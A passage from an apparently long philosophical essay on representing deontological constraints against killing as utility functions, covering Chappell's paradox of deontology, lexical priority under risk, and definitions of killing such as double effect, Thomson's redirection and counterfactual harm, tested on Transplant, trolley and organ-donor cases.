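where D is the number of killings that anyone commits as a means of saving other people, and P is the penalty for each. If P is above 4, this function protects the healthy patient, tells the nurse to call security, and forbids the killing in Prevention. The doctor may deliver her medicine, because an ordinary murder carries no extra penalty. These are better results than either a shared penalty on all killings or an agent-relative one can give. But if P is above 5.25, the function still recommends killing one person to stop the five surgeons in the earlier case.

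Dougherty credits Caspar Hare with another version. Hare found it implausible to rank one preventive killing as worse than two other killings, and suggested giving special importance to the actions that make the difference between the two outcomes being compared. But if an action matters more in some comparisons than in others, the ranking may not correspond to a single number for each outcome.

Cox and Hammerton argue that Setiya still relies on agent-relative reasons. In their view, any agent-neutral reason of the sort he describes derives from an agent-relative one. In Transplant, then, the nurse should want the surgeon to refrain because *he* has a reason not to kill. A ranking that starts with her preference would then get the explanation backwards, even if it gave the right verdict.

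If they are right, U = S − PD could still be usable, since a function can rank options correctly without including the reasons the ranking is correct. The dispute matters more for someone who wants to justify P. Setiya needs to show that a preventive killing is so bad that everyone should prefer several ordinary murders to it.

### Chappell's new paradox of deontology

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks nobody can show this without caring too little about the other victims. He first stated the argument in *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) and gave a fuller version in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Five people are each about to murder a different victim, and an agent called Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person. The argument compares four outcomes:

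- **Five Killings:** Protagonist does nothing, and the five murders go ahead.
- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** Protagonist kills one person, and this prevents the five murders.
- **Failed Prevention:** Protagonist kills one person to prevent the murders, but they happen anyway.
- **Six Killings:** Protagonist kills his victim for fun, and the five murders go ahead.

Chappell calls one outcome "vastly" preferable to another if the preference for it should be stronger than the preference for one fewer ordinary murder. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

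1. Protagonist acts wrongly in One Killing to Prevent Five, and should have left things at Five Killings.
2. When an agent wrongly brings about one outcome instead of a permissible alternative, bystanders should prefer the alternative.
3. So bystanders should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
4. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention, because Failed Prevention contains five additional murders and nothing to compensate for them.
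5. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings. The same six people die, and trying to save five lives is no worse a motive than killing for fun.
6. So Five Killings is vastly preferable to Six Killings.
7. But Five Killings and Six Killings differ by one ordinary murder, so neither can be vastly preferable to the other.

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other. Someone who accepts the constraint in step 1 must therefore reject step 2, 4 or 5.

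The utility functions already described reject different steps. With every penalty set at 5, they give these scores:

| Outcome | Shared penalty on preventive killings | Protagonist's own function | A bystander's own function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Failed Prevention | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Six Killings | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The shared function violates step 5 because it ranks killing someone in a failed attempt to save five people below killing him for fun. Removing the penalty when the attempt fails would raise Failed Prevention to 0, but that would tie it with One Killing to Prevent Five. Once Protagonist had killed his victim, the function would assign the same value whether the five lived or died. Choosing other numbers wouldn't help much. One Killing to Prevent Five must score below 1 and Failed Prevention must score at least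 0, so saving the five must add less than one life's worth of value.

Setiya defends preferring the five murders. He argues that once the five can be saved only through a wrongful killing, "the damage has been done", and their situation is already as bad as if they were going to die. On his view, One Killing to Prevent Five is worse than Five Killings because it "starts out the same and then declines". Chappell replies that if most of the damage is done before the murders happen, preventing them achieves little, which is hard to believe when five people's lives depend on whether the attempt succeeds.

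Agent-relative functions avoid the contradiction by dropping step 2. Protagonist ranks Five Killings above One Killing to Prevent Five, but a bystander ranks them in the opposite order. Chappell calls this position "quiet" deontology, because the constraint applies only to the person who would break it. He attributes to Setiya a "robust" deontology, on which everyone should oppose the killing.

*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, Chappell's summary of the published version of the argument, uses a weaker second step. The contradiction arises even if an impartial bystander is merely permitted, rather than required, to prefer Five Killings. A defender of the constraint therefore can't avoid the contradiction by saying that bystanders may have either preference.

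According to Chappell's *Deontologists shouldn't vote*, nearly every deontologist who commented on the paper ended up endorsing the quiet view, including all the critical referees. The exceptions were Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting because, it said, all contemporary deontologists obviously held the quiet view already.

A reader of Chappell's 2021 version defended a position of this kind by separating how bad a situation is from how much wrongdoing it contains. In the reader's example, two teenagers recklessly throw a rock and injure a woman, who stays home instead of gathering food. The next day her tribe moves on. Had she gone out, she would have caught a virus from bats that would have killed all 150 members of the tribe. We can be glad the teenagers threw the rock and still think they were wrong to throw it. Chappell answers that nobody could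 have foreseen this benefit, whereas everyone can see the benefit of Protagonist's killing. If everyone should want Protagonist to kill, he asks, why should Protagonist care more about avoiding the wrong than about doing what everyone rightly wants?

Chappell also applies the quiet view to people who could interfere. Suppose a robot will push a man in front of a trolley to save five people if onlookers approve it by majority vote. One onlooker is a utilitarian and the others are quiet deontologists. The deontologists may refuse to vote for the push, since that could make them complicit, but they have no reason to vote against it. Chappell thinks they should abstain and let the utilitarian decide.

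Chappell goes further and argues that quiet deontologists should stop publicly opposing consequentialism, since they should hope that other people act on it. A commenter on his summary objected that violating someone's rights would rarely do more good in real cases, so quiet deontologists can expect better results if people generally believe in constraints. Chappell largely agreed, but doubted that this would justify opposing beneficial public policies.

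The commenter's reply may justify teaching the nurse to protect patients as a general rule. But if she knows that the surgeon will succeed and that the killing will have no other effects, her own function still ranks not calling security above calling it.

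## Infinite penalties and the risk of killing

A finite penalty for killing stops protecting the healthy patient once the killing would save enough people, no matter whose killings the function counts. Someone who thinks no number of lives saved could justify the killing needs a penalty that no number can outweigh.

Several philosophers have defended prohibitions this strong. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) cites Kant on breaking promises, Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent and, more tentatively, Nozick on violating rights. He also mentions Cardinal Newman, who thought a single venial sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

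### Two scores instead of one

The obvious method is to set k to infinity, so that any outcome with a killing has a utility of −∞. This works in Transplant, but it fails when the surgeon is unsure what will happen. Any nonzero chance of killing someone gives an option an expected utility of −∞, so a one-in-a-million risk ranks equally with certain murder. If every option carries some such risk, they all have the same expected utility and the surgeon may choose any of them. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls this the Permissiveness Problem.

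Lexical priority avoids it by giving each outcome two scores,

(−K, S)

where K is the number of killings the chooser commits by acting now and S is the number of survivors. We compare the first scores, and use the second only to break ties, much as we alphabetize words by their second letters only when the first letters match. Operating scores (−1, 5) and refraining scores (0, 1), so refraining ranks higher, and it would still do so if the operation saved a million people. In Rescue the scores are (0, 5) and (0, 1), so the doctor should give the drug to the five.

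When every outcome is certain, this ranking meets both demands. It also forbids the killing in Prevention but, like any large penalty on killing, ranks turning the trolley in Switch below letting it run. When outcomes are uncertain, we average each score separately. A 50% chance of killing someone then has a first score of −0.5 and a one-in-a-million chance has −0.000001, so the two no longer tie.

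### The continuity axiom

A drawback of this ranking is that no single number can replace the two scores. Expected utility theory relies on several axioms about preferences, including continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that a gamble with a high enough chance of A, and otherwise C, is also better than B.

Let A be five survivors and no killing, B one survivor and no killing, and C five survivors and a killing by the surgeon. A gamble that yields C with probability p, and otherwise A, scores (−p, 5), while B scores (0, 1). B therefore ranks higher for every p above zero, however small. But if U is any function that gives each outcome one real number, with A highest and C lowest, the gamble has the higher expected utility whenever

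p < (U(A) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(C)).

The right-hand side is always positive, so no such function can rank B above all of these gambles.

A single number can still represent the ranking of certain outcomes. One function that does so is

U = S/(S + 1) − K.

The first term never reaches 1, so no number of survivors can make up for a killing, but each additional survivor still raises the utility. With a 1% chance of a killing, however, the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.82, compared with 0.5 for B, so the function ranks the gamble above B, while the two-score ranking puts it below.

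We can give up continuity and keep the rest of the theory. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that without continuity we can still compare gambles by expected utility, but the utilities are lists of numbers that we compare lexically. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* notes that such rankings still satisfy the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two options to survive mixing each with the same third option. A surgeon with lexical priorities can therefore be consistent, but the choices his ranking requires are a problem.

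### Donors who might be alive

Many transplants use organs from people whom doctors have declared dead, and doctors can be wrong. The American review of cancelled donations raised this worry, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often a team removes organs from someone still alive. Suppose the chance is 0.9% per donor, which is surely far too high, and that each donor's organs save three people.

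Huemer argues that anyone who gives a prohibition lexical priority has three options when it is uncertain whether an act would break it. They can forbid every act that might break the prohibition, only acts that are certain to break it, or acts whose probability of breaking it is above some threshold.

If the function forbids any risk of killing, transplants from dead donors have to end. Removing the organs has a first score of −0.009 and refusing has 0, so refusing ranks higher, even if the chance of killing were one in a billion. Living donors could not give a kidney either, because the operation might kill them.

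Strict lexical priority gives the wrong answer even in Rescue. Suppose the scarce drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a million, and that a doctor who accidentally gives someone a fatal injection has killed them. Treating five patients is then more likely to kill someone than treating one, and treating nobody carries no such risk, so the doctor would have to let all six die. Strict lexical priority therefore fails the demand to save more lives in almost any real hospital.

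If the function forbids only acts that are certain to kill, the prohibition never applies. A real surgeon could not be completely sure that cutting open the healthy patient in the waiting room would kill him, because the patient might have just died of a burst blood vessel. Given that doubt, saving enough other patients would justify cutting him open.

A threshold looks more sensible. If it is 1%, a team may remove organs from a donor with a 0.9% chance of being alive. But the chance that 100 such procurements include at least one killing is

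1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So the function allows each procurement but forbids the series of them. Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and you may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where one act changes the effect of the other, such as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. Two procurements from donors who die months apart don't affect each other in this way.

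A surgeon could respond by keeping a running total of the risks she has taken. However, a second procurement would bring her total to 1.8%, so she would have to retire after the first. Greater care would only delay her retirement. If the risk were one in 100,000 per donor, the total would pass 1% after about 1,000 donors, far fewer than American teams use in a year.

Huemer, whose own example is criminal trials, adds that we would have to decide whose risks to include in the total. If we include everyone's, a surgeon in Ohio might have to turn down a donor because of an operation in Texas. If we include only the surgeon's own, two surgeons could get opposite instructions about the same donor because one has had a longer career.

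Huemer thinks that limiting the prohibition to intentional killing doesn't help much. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could say he never intended to kill innocent people, since his plan would have worked equally well if everyone there had been a combatant. If we reject this excuse because he had good reason to believe the people there were innocent, we have to say how good the reason must be, so we again need a threshold.

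### Two skiers and one bullet

Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) brought the problem with a series of risks into the debate. In their example, two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You believe that you should kill deliberate attackers to protect their victims but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. You can't tell whether these skiers know what they are doing.

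Suppose your threshold is 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a version in which you are such a good marksman that you can kill both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 15% risk, so judging each shot separately would imply that you may shoot both skiers only if you use two bullets, which is hard to believe.

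Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that constraints protect people individually. A skier can object to being shot because he himself may be innocent, but the chance that one or the other is innocent isn't a risk to any particular person. On this view, since neither skier's own chance of being innocent reaches 10%, you may shoot both, regardless of how many bullets you use.

This reply handles the 100 procurements well. Each donor has a 0.9% chance of being alive, no single person faces the 60% risk, and the hospital may carry on. Lee-Stronach points out that the reply works only if the duty is owed to particular people. If the duty is to avoid killing anyone at all, the 60% risk matters again. Separate risks to the same person can also add up to more than the threshold. A patient might need three drugs, each with a 0.9% chance of killing her. A doctor may give her any one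 of them, but all three together have about a 2.7% chance of killing her.

Huemer found a worse problem with applying a risk threshold to each person separately. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the threshold is 10%, the shooting exceeds it but the bombing does not, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of living in the chosen city.

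The same trick works in a hospital. Suppose a machine can pick one of 200 healthy patients at random and kill him by filling his room with gas, leaving his organs fit for five others. Each patient's risk is 0.5%, which is below a threshold of 1%, so the surgeon may switch the machine on. Applying the constraint to each person separately therefore forbids killing the healthy patient in Transplant, but it allows the surgeon to arrange to kill someone without knowing in advance whom.

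### Deriving a threshold

A threshold of risk also seems as arbitrary as a threshold of lives saved. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a limit from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. If the coin lands heads, the first ticket pays nothing and the second pays $1, but the first has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2.

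Tarsney's main example is a man who can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house. Applied to donors, the argument uses four outcomes:

| Option | Donor alive (probability p) | Donor dead (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Best: the team respects the constraint | Third: the organs go to waste |
| Remove organs | Worst: the team kills the donor | Second: the patients live |

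Refusing has the better chance of the best outcome and can't lead to the worst one. The only other comparison is the chance of doing at least as well as the second-best outcome, which is p for refusing and 1 − p for removing the organs. Refusing therefore dominates exactly when p is at least 0.5. This reasoning doesn't require averaging over outcomes, so it works even if the best and worst outcomes have infinite value.

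The limit can be lower if the benefit is uncertain. In the promise case, it falls to 0.4 if there is a one-in-three chance that the football game the man wants to see will be worse than painting. But even a limit of 0.4 would let a team remove organs from someone who had a 39% chance of being alive. Tarsney admits that such limits look far too lax for serious wrongs like punishing the innocent, and presents them as a minimum standard that other principles could make stricter.

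The derivation also assumes that leaving a living donor alone is better than saving the patients. The two-score ranking (−K, S) doesn't satisfy this assumption, because refraining from a killing earns no credit beyond a first score of zero. Saving the patients is then the best outcome, and only removing the organs can achieve it, so refusing dominates only if the donor is certainly alive. Tarsney notes that if the chooser is also very uncertain about the value of everything else in the outcome, this assumption is unnecessary and the limit can be much lower.

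Tarsney proposes scoring each choice in a series of risks separately and not scoring the series as a whole. All 100 procurements are then permissible. Shooting both skiers with one bullet is also permissible, because you could have shot them separately, so this counts as two choices. But if your only options are to shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a 15% risk, which exceeds a 10% threshold, so you would have to let twenty people die. Tarsney accepts this result but admits that it is very counterintuitive.

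He thinks every absolutist who tolerates some risk must accept something similar. Suppose it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people in different places may each do so, and one person may do it a thousand times, whether over her life or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons. She may also press a master button that has the same effect. It shouldn't matter if the separate buttons then disappear, if the risks turn out to be linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if she learns their names. But by then she is knowingly killing ten people to save 10,000. Tarsney suggests that an absolutist should object when the separate buttons disappear, because a thousand choices then become one.

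### Ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach defends lexical priority by letting the chooser leave very unlikely possibilities out of the calculation. In his example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She gives pedestrians' lives lexical priority over passengers' satisfaction, but she can't rule out every chance of a death. Lee-Stronach thinks she should ignore a possibility if it is much less likely than the alternatives, for instance if the odds are below 1 to 99. The right cutoff varies with the situation. It is the one that would produce the best results as a general rule, given the official's limited time and evidence.

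At 0.9%, the odds that a donor is alive are just below 1 to 99, so the team would ignore that possibility, give both options a first score of zero and proceed, saving the three patients. A director planning 100 procurements has a harder question, because the chance that at least one donor is alive is too large to ignore. Lee-Stronach says that lexical priority alone doesn't determine whether to consider the risk to each identified person or the risk that someone will die. That requires a fuller moral theory. If the theory considers only the risk to each identified person, it allows the program to continue, but it also allows continued use of the machine that kills one of 200 patients.

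The justification for the cutoff also seems weaker for donors than for speed limits. Pedestrians may die whatever the official does, so a rule that keeps her from wasting time on remote possibilities could reduce deaths. A transplant team that ignores a 0.9% risk will kill about nine donors in every thousand, while a team that refuses all donors will kill none. If we judge rules by killings first and survivors second, refusing all donors is the better rule. Lee-Stronach's cutoff can justify transplantation only if we may choose it partly for the sake of the patients who need organs, which strict lexical priority doesn't allow.

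### Limiting the value of saving lives

In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected utility by capping the total value of the lesser good, as in the function S/(S + 1) − K. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of patients saved could then justify a certain killing, but a small risk of killing might be worth taking.

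Suppose saving n people is worth 100n/(n + 1). Saving three is worth 75, and a 0.9% risk of killing carries an expected penalty of 9, so the team may remove the organs. But if the director must approve or reject 100 procurements together, the expected penalty is 900 and the benefit is less than 100. The function therefore allows each procurement on its own but forbids all 100 together, as a threshold does.

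The ceiling also weakens the goal of saving lives. Saving more people for certain always ranks above saving fewer, so the function passes Rescue. But saving ten people for certain is worth 90.9, and a 90% chance of saving a million is worth just under 90, so the function ranks saving the ten higher. A formula that rises more slowly would avoid this result at these numbers, but any ceiling produces a similar result at larger numbers.

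### A finite penalty that depends on the risk

Huemer's own solution is to give killing a finite weight. If an act that is sure to kill someone gets a penalty of W, an act with probability p of killing someone gets a penalty of pW. A hundred procurements then carry 100 times the penalty of one and do 100 times as much good, so if each is permissible, the series is too.

This limits the penalty, W. If W includes the loss of the victim's life, a 0.9% risk is worth taking to save three people only if W is below 3/0.009, or about 333 lives. A function that allows these procurements would therefore also rank killing the healthy patient above sparing him if his body could save 334 people. It meets both demands in Transplant and Rescue, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the killing is wrong however many people it saves. With a more realistic error rate, W could be far higher.

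Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, suggests a way to loosen the connection between the two cases. He argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the act was, at the time, to kill someone innocent. In his example, a demolition worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, she had checked the building and thought there was a 1% chance that it was occupied. In the other, she had heard a voice and thought the chance was 80%. Lazar thinks she wrongs the man more seriously in the second version because she shows him less respect and makes his safety depend more on luck.

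Lazar illustrates the idea with a penalty that rises from 50 to 100 as the killer becomes more certain that the victim is innocent. If we measure the penalty in lives and apply the same numbers to the chance that a donor is alive, the expected cost of an act is

p(50 + 50p).

The function subtracts about 0.45 lives for a single procurement, which saves three, and 100 for killing the healthy patient, which saves five. Outcomes have to include both the death and the risk the killer took, but the function still gives each outcome one number and satisfies continuity.

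It also forbids using the machine. Lazar thinks the relevant probability is that of killing *some* innocent person, not a particular one, and the surgeon who switches on the machine is certain to kill someone. The surgeon therefore incurs the full penalty of 100, even though each patient's risk is only 0.5%.

A rising penalty treats a series of procurements a little differently from separate acts. A director who approves 100 procurements at once accepts a 60% chance of killing someone, so each death would carry a penalty of about 80 lives. The expected penalty is 72 lives, compared with 45 if the teams decide separately. Both are well below the 300 lives saved. But a penalty that rose steeply enough to rule out killing the healthy patient to save thousands of others could make the program as a whole impermissible while still allowing each procurement.

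Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks deontologists shouldn't multiply penalties by probabilities. He imagines a driver who can reach a famine in time only by crossing farmland. She may not cross when local children are likely to be playing there, but she may during the harvest, when a strict rule keeps them away. In his view, the risk matters because prohibitions apply to intentional acts, and a change in risk can change which act a person is performing. A surgeon who removes organs from someone she has good reason to believe is dead would then be performing a different kind of act from Thomson's surgeon.

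## Defining the kind of killing to be penalised

Tenenbaum's view and every penalty for killing depend on sorting acts into kinds. The ordinary meaning of "kill" doesn't sort them well, because it covers the passer-by who turns the trolley in Switch and leaves out some ways of bringing about a death that seem just as bad as killing.

Four more cases help to test other definitions:

- **Withheld Cure:** The healthy patient has caught an infection that a cheap antibiotic would cure. If the surgeon withholds it, the patient will die tonight and his organs will save the five.
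- **Gas:** A hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but this releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. The case is Foot's.
- **Loop:** This is the case from Awad's online survey in which the side track leads back to the five, and only the one man's body can stop the trolley.
- **Risky Surgery:** A patient agrees to an operation that cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Half would survive without it. The numbers come from a treatment described by Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*.

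A good definition would apply the penalty in Transplant, Withheld Cure and Gas, but not in Switch, Loop, Risky Surgery or Rescue. The verdict on Loop is one of the less certain ones, though most participants in the survey approved of turning the trolley there.

### Killing and letting die

Foot distinguished negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. She thought even the strongest positive duty counts for less than a negative one, since nobody may commit murder to get food for their starving children. A penalty based on her distinction would apply to killing but not to letting die.

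This definition works in Transplant, Rescue and Gas. But it penalises turning the trolley in Switch and Loop, and it penalises the surgeon whose patient dies in Risky Surgery. It also fails in Withheld Cure. The surgeon who withholds the antibiotic kills nobody, so the function scores withholding it at 5 and giving it at 1.

Foot discussed a case like this, in which people refuse food to a beggar because they want his body for medical research. She suggested that we would see this as a violation of a negative duty. That verdict seems right, but the distinction between injuring people and failing to help them does not easily support it, because refusing food to a beggar is a failure to help.

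We could instead count a death as a killing whenever the person who let it happen had a strict duty to prevent it, but in Transplant the penalty would then favor operating. Foot accepted that a parent who lets a child starve may be guilty of murder, and a doctor surely owes his patient a cheap antibiotic. The five are also his patients, so if every patient he fails to save counts as a killing, refraining scores 1 − 5k and operating scores 5 − k.

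### Aiming at a death

Someone has a use for the beggar's death, but not for the death of the patient who doesn't get the drug in Rescue. Under the doctrine of double effect, this is the important difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a 1949 version with four conditions. The act must not be bad in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

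A function based on the middle two conditions would penalize only deaths that the chooser intends as an end or a means. Turning the trolley in Switch would carry no penalty, because the death on the side track does not help save the five. Risky Surgery would carry none either, because the surgeon wants the patient to live. Withholding the antibiotic would carry a penalty, because the surgeon is waiting for the patient to die.

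Foot used Gas to argue against the doctrine. Making the gas would not be penalised, because the death in the next room is of no use to anyone, but she thought the dead patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued.

Loop causes the opposite problem, because the man's death there looks like a means of saving the five. Thomson denied that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference. A defender of double effect can point out that approval in Awad's survey was nine points lower in Loop than in Switch, so some people seem to respond to the difference, but most don't treat Loop like Transplant.

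### What the surgeon intends

The surgeon in Transplant could deny that he intends the patient's death. He wants the organs and would be delighted if the patient somehow survived without them. Foot mocked this defense by imagining her trapped cavers saying they didn't want to kill the fat man, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought his death was too close to the explosion to count as a side effect, but admitted it would be difficult to say how close is close enough. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

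One of Foot's observations can be used to defend the surgeon. She wrote that if the man on the side track found a foothold and survived, the tram driver would not jump off and kill him with a crowbar. The judge who needs an innocent man dead would have to make sure he died. By this test, the surgeon is like the driver, because once he has the organs he doesn't need the patient to die. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if intended means include only what the agent strictly needs.

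Writing the definition in symbols doesn't remove the problem. A causal model is a set of variables, with equations that determine the value of each from its causes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts a definition of intention to such models. Leaving out some details, someone who does a intends a set of results Z if

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with Z as it would be under a)

where a′ ranges over the alternatives, and no smaller set within Z passes the same test. The idea is that if Z were guaranteed anyway, the chooser would have no need to do a.

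If utility is the number of survivors, operating is worth 5. In one model of Transplant, removing the organs has two separate effects: the five receive them, and the healthy patient dies. If the five were guaranteed the organs, refraining would be worth 6 and the surgeon would not operate, so he intends them to get the organs. If only the death were guaranteed, refraining would be worth 0 and he would still operate, so he does not intend the death.

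In another model, the operation kills the patient and his death makes the organs available. If the death were guaranteed, refraining would be worth 5, the same as operating, so the surgeon does intend the death. The two models give the same outcomes for operating and for refraining. They differ only in whether the death is a step toward obtaining the organs, and that determines whether the penalty applies.

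*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis, 2024) describes a smart-home program with a similar rule, which forbids using a negative consequence as the causal means of a positive one. Its programmers supply a list of common-sense causal relations, so in Transplant they would have to choose between the two models. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) bases intention on the agent's own beliefs about causes, which would leave the choice to the surgeon.

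Our ordinary judgments about intention may not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who turns a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People may say that he intends the workman's death but deny that someone who turns the trolley to save five people does, although the death plays the same causal role in both cases. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that we are more likely to call a result intentional when we disapprove of it. If so, we may say that the surgeon intends the patient's death partly because we already think he acts wrongly.

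### Quinn's repair

Warren Quinn avoided the question of whether the surgeon intends the death. Pruss (2020) explains in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness* that Quinn thought the traditional doctrine would implausibly permit crushing a fetus's skull to get it through the birth canal, since the doctor intends only to make the head smaller. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) therefore ruled against choices in which the agent directly intends to affect someone and this harms them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Such choices involve an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

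Under Quinn's version, the killing counts even if the surgeon wanted only the organs, because he certainly intends to do something to the healthy patient for the sake of the five, and the patient dies of it. This version also suits a finite penalty, because Quinn thought that harm of this kind can be justified but needs a greater benefit than other harm does.

However, the repair doesn't solve the problem with Gas, because nobody there intends to affect the patient in the next room. It makes the problem with Loop worse, because whoever turns the trolley clearly uses the man's body. Taken literally, it also covers Risky Surgery, since the surgeon intends to cut the patient open and may kill him by doing so. We can exclude that case by adding the condition that the patient did not agree to the operation for his own benefit.

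Another objection concerns Quinn's explanation of why such harm is worse. Reibetanz (1998) argues in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect* that this explanation would make some apparently permissible actions wrong, because people can do them for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* keeps Quinn's distinction but offers a new rationale for it. The paper claims only that, other things equal, harming someone in this way needs a stronger justification than harming someone as a side effect.

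### Redirecting a threat

Thomson's 1985 proposal distinguishes the cases without referring to anyone's intentions. The passer-by in Switch makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, whereas the surgeon introduces a new threat. Pushing a man off a footbridge also makes a trolley threaten one person instead of five, so Thomson added that the means of redirecting the threat must not themselves violate the one person's rights.

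A penalty on creating new threats allows turning the trolley in both Switch and Loop, and forbids making the gas. But it doesn't cover withholding an antibiotic, which adds no threat to the one the infection already poses, and it does cover the surgeon in Risky Surgery, who creates a new threat.

| Case | Should the penalty apply? | Killing | Intended death | Quinn's version | New threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
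| Transplant | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Withheld Cure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gas | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Switch | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Loop | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Risky Surgery, if the patient dies | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rescue | No | No | No | No | No |

We could match every verdict by combining definitions. The function would penalize anyone who kills by introducing a new threat or who lets someone die in order to use their body, unless the victim accepted the risk for their own benefit. But the combined definition is close to a list of the verdicts we wanted, so we have little reason to trust it in a case we haven't considered.

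Thomson later gave up the verdict on Switch. In her 2008 argument, which Simkulet (2023) restates in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, the passer-by has a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto himself. He may do this but doesn't have to. Thomson thought that if he declines, it would be indecent to turn the trolley onto someone else and force on that person a sacrifice he was unwilling to make himself. According to an Oxford University Press textbook summary, if turning the trolley onto the one is unacceptable here, it should also be unacceptable when there is no third option.

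If Thomson was right, a simple penalty on killing gives the right result in Switch, and perhaps in Loop too. Kamm (2024) discusses how the distinction between killing and letting die might then make the trolley problem disappear. Withheld Cure and Risky Surgery would still need separate treatment.

In *Character and the Trolley*, Shaver finds the argument unconvincing because most people already know that the one man doesn't consent, and they still think letting five people die is worse. He also complains that part of the argument doesn't use the third option. That part is only the claim that killing the man without his consent is wrong when the passer-by may let the trolley run, which is the point in dispute. Most of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey agreed with the usual verdict, so a function that ranks turning the trolley last still faces a lot of opposition.

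### Whether the victims have reason to care

Chappell thinks none of these distinctions should decide who lives. He imagines five people on a track whose rescuers keep changing their minds. One rescuer prefers allowing deaths to causing them, and another notices that the side track loops back. The five care whether they live or die and have no reason to care how a philosopher would classify the rescue.

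Chappell also argues for killing the one person in a version of Transplant. Suppose God lets someone choose between two worlds by pressing a button. In one, five patients die for lack of organs. In the other, a freak accident kills a passer-by outside the hospital and his organs save the five. Chappell thinks it is clearly right to choose the second world. Now suppose the accident involves a razor-sharp wire that the wind blows to neck height, and instead of pressing a button, the chooser must either hang the wire there or throw it away. Nothing has changed for any of the six people, so Chappell thinks the chooser should hang the wire.

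Someone who accepts a constraint against killing can object to pressing the button. Pressing it ensures the death of a man who would otherwise have lived, so it may already be a killing even though the accident looks like chance. The healthy patient in Thomson's case also has a reason to care about one of these distinctions, because he refused to give up his organs and the surgeon would override that refusal. Chappell's objection is more convincing about Loop, because it is hard to see why anyone on either track should care where the rails go after the point where the man stands.

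### Counterfactual harm

Researchers working on automated decisions in medicine and driving have proposed definitions of harm that are exact enough to use in a utility function. Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here a is the action, y is its actual result and y* is a result that the default might have had instead. They then subtract harm from utility,

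V = U − λh

where λ plays the same role as the penalty k. If several people are affected, we can add up the harm to each.

Suppose survival is worth 1 to each person. The scores for the test cases depend heavily on the default:

| Case | Default action | Score for saving the five | Score for saving the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Leave the healthy patient alone | 5 − λ | 1 |
| Transplant | Save as many patients as possible | 5 | 1 − 5λ |
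| Withheld Cure | Do nothing for anyone | 5 | 1 |
| Withheld Cure | Give the antibiotic | 5 − λ | 1 |
| Rescue | Treat nobody | 5 | 1 |
| Rescue | Treat the patient who arrived first | 5 − λ | 1 |
| Switch | Let the trolley run | 5 − λ | 1 |

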